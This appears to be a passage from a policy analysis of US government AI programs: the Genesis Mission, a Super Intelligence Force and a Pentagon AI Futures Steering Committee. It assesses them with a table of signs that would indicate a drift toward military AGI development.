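The Pentagon committee is the only one of the three with AGI in its written duties. Senator Mike Rounds proposed it in July 2025 in a bill titled *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025). Congress included a version in the defense act that became law that December, under the name Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. According to ETO's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the defense secretary had to establish the committee by April 1, 2026, it must meet every quarter, and its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

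Its members are senior defense officials. According to Lawfare, they are supposed to forecast how AI will develop, assess what rivals are doing and plan for advanced systems such as AGI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold emphasize another duty, writing Pentagon policy for evaluating AGI and reducing its risks. These are planning tasks and don't include building an AGI.

An amendment proposed in June 2026 and posted by the House Rules Committee would have the Pentagon's AI office set up a team to monitor China's progress toward AGI. The team could produce the evidence that the commission lacked when it called for a race. It would also belong to an organization whose budget might grow if China seemed to be ahead, much like the Air Force during the missile gap.

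### The signs applied

In the table, "present" means that the condition existed by December 2026. For the Force and the committee, the condition existed from the start, so "present" is a baseline for future auditors and not evidence of a change. "Absent" includes cases in which a body has no research, computers or technical teams that could show the sign.

| Sign | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force | Pentagon committee |
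|---|---|---|---|
| Money moves from research to products | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| Military officials take over decisions | Absent at the top | Present in part | Present by law |
| Tests reward attacks | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| More work becomes secret | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Researchers stop publishing | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| Staff come from military work or leave for it | Unknown | Present among its leaders | Present by law |
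| Military users get computers first | Unknown | Absent | Absent |
| Military teams escape safety rules | Unknown | Absent | Absent |

Seven of the eight entries for Genesis are "unknown" because an order and a budget show only what officials planned, not what staff did. The secretary's first annual report was due by November 24, 2026. Trump asked for it to cover publications and users, which could help fill in two or three of the unknown entries, but he didn't ask for waiting times on the computers or a list of exemptions from safety rules.

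### What is missing from the 2024 proposal

None of the three efforts combines the AGI mission, long contracts and DX rating that the commission asked for. Genesis has computers and laboratories, but its mission is scientific and the order doesn't provide for a priority rating. The Force has the president's attention, but it has no laboratory and only 120 days to do its work. The Pentagon committee can recommend a policy on AGI but has no mandate to build AGI.

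The armed forces can also get general-purpose models for planning or targeting without asking the Energy Department. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. This makes it less likely that Genesis will be pressed to produce weapons beyond its existing nuclear work, but it also means that a peaceful Genesis would be little evidence about American military AI as a whole.

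The Genesis Mission is only a partial test of whether a superiority rationale leads to weapons, because Trump justified it as part of a race but also named scientific fields for it to work on. If it stays mostly civilian, that will support the view that naming civilian products early helps keep a project civilian, but it won't show whether a project with the same rationale would turn to weapons if nobody named any.

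The clearest reason to change this judgment would be if Congress funded the training of a general model with AGI as the stated goal. The energy secretary could also add AGI to the Genesis challenges at an annual review, though he would need far more computing power to pursue it seriously. It would also be strong evidence if frontier laboratories signed long contracts to train models for the government instead of selling it access to commercial ones. A priority rating for AI chips would be weaker evidence, since the government might want the chips for fusion research. The reports due in January and February 2027 could recommend any of these steps.

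A government could also start such a project without announcing it. If the new supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge spent months training one general model while the fusion and materials teams waited, Genesis would be turning into an AGI project, regardless of the purpose stated in its order.
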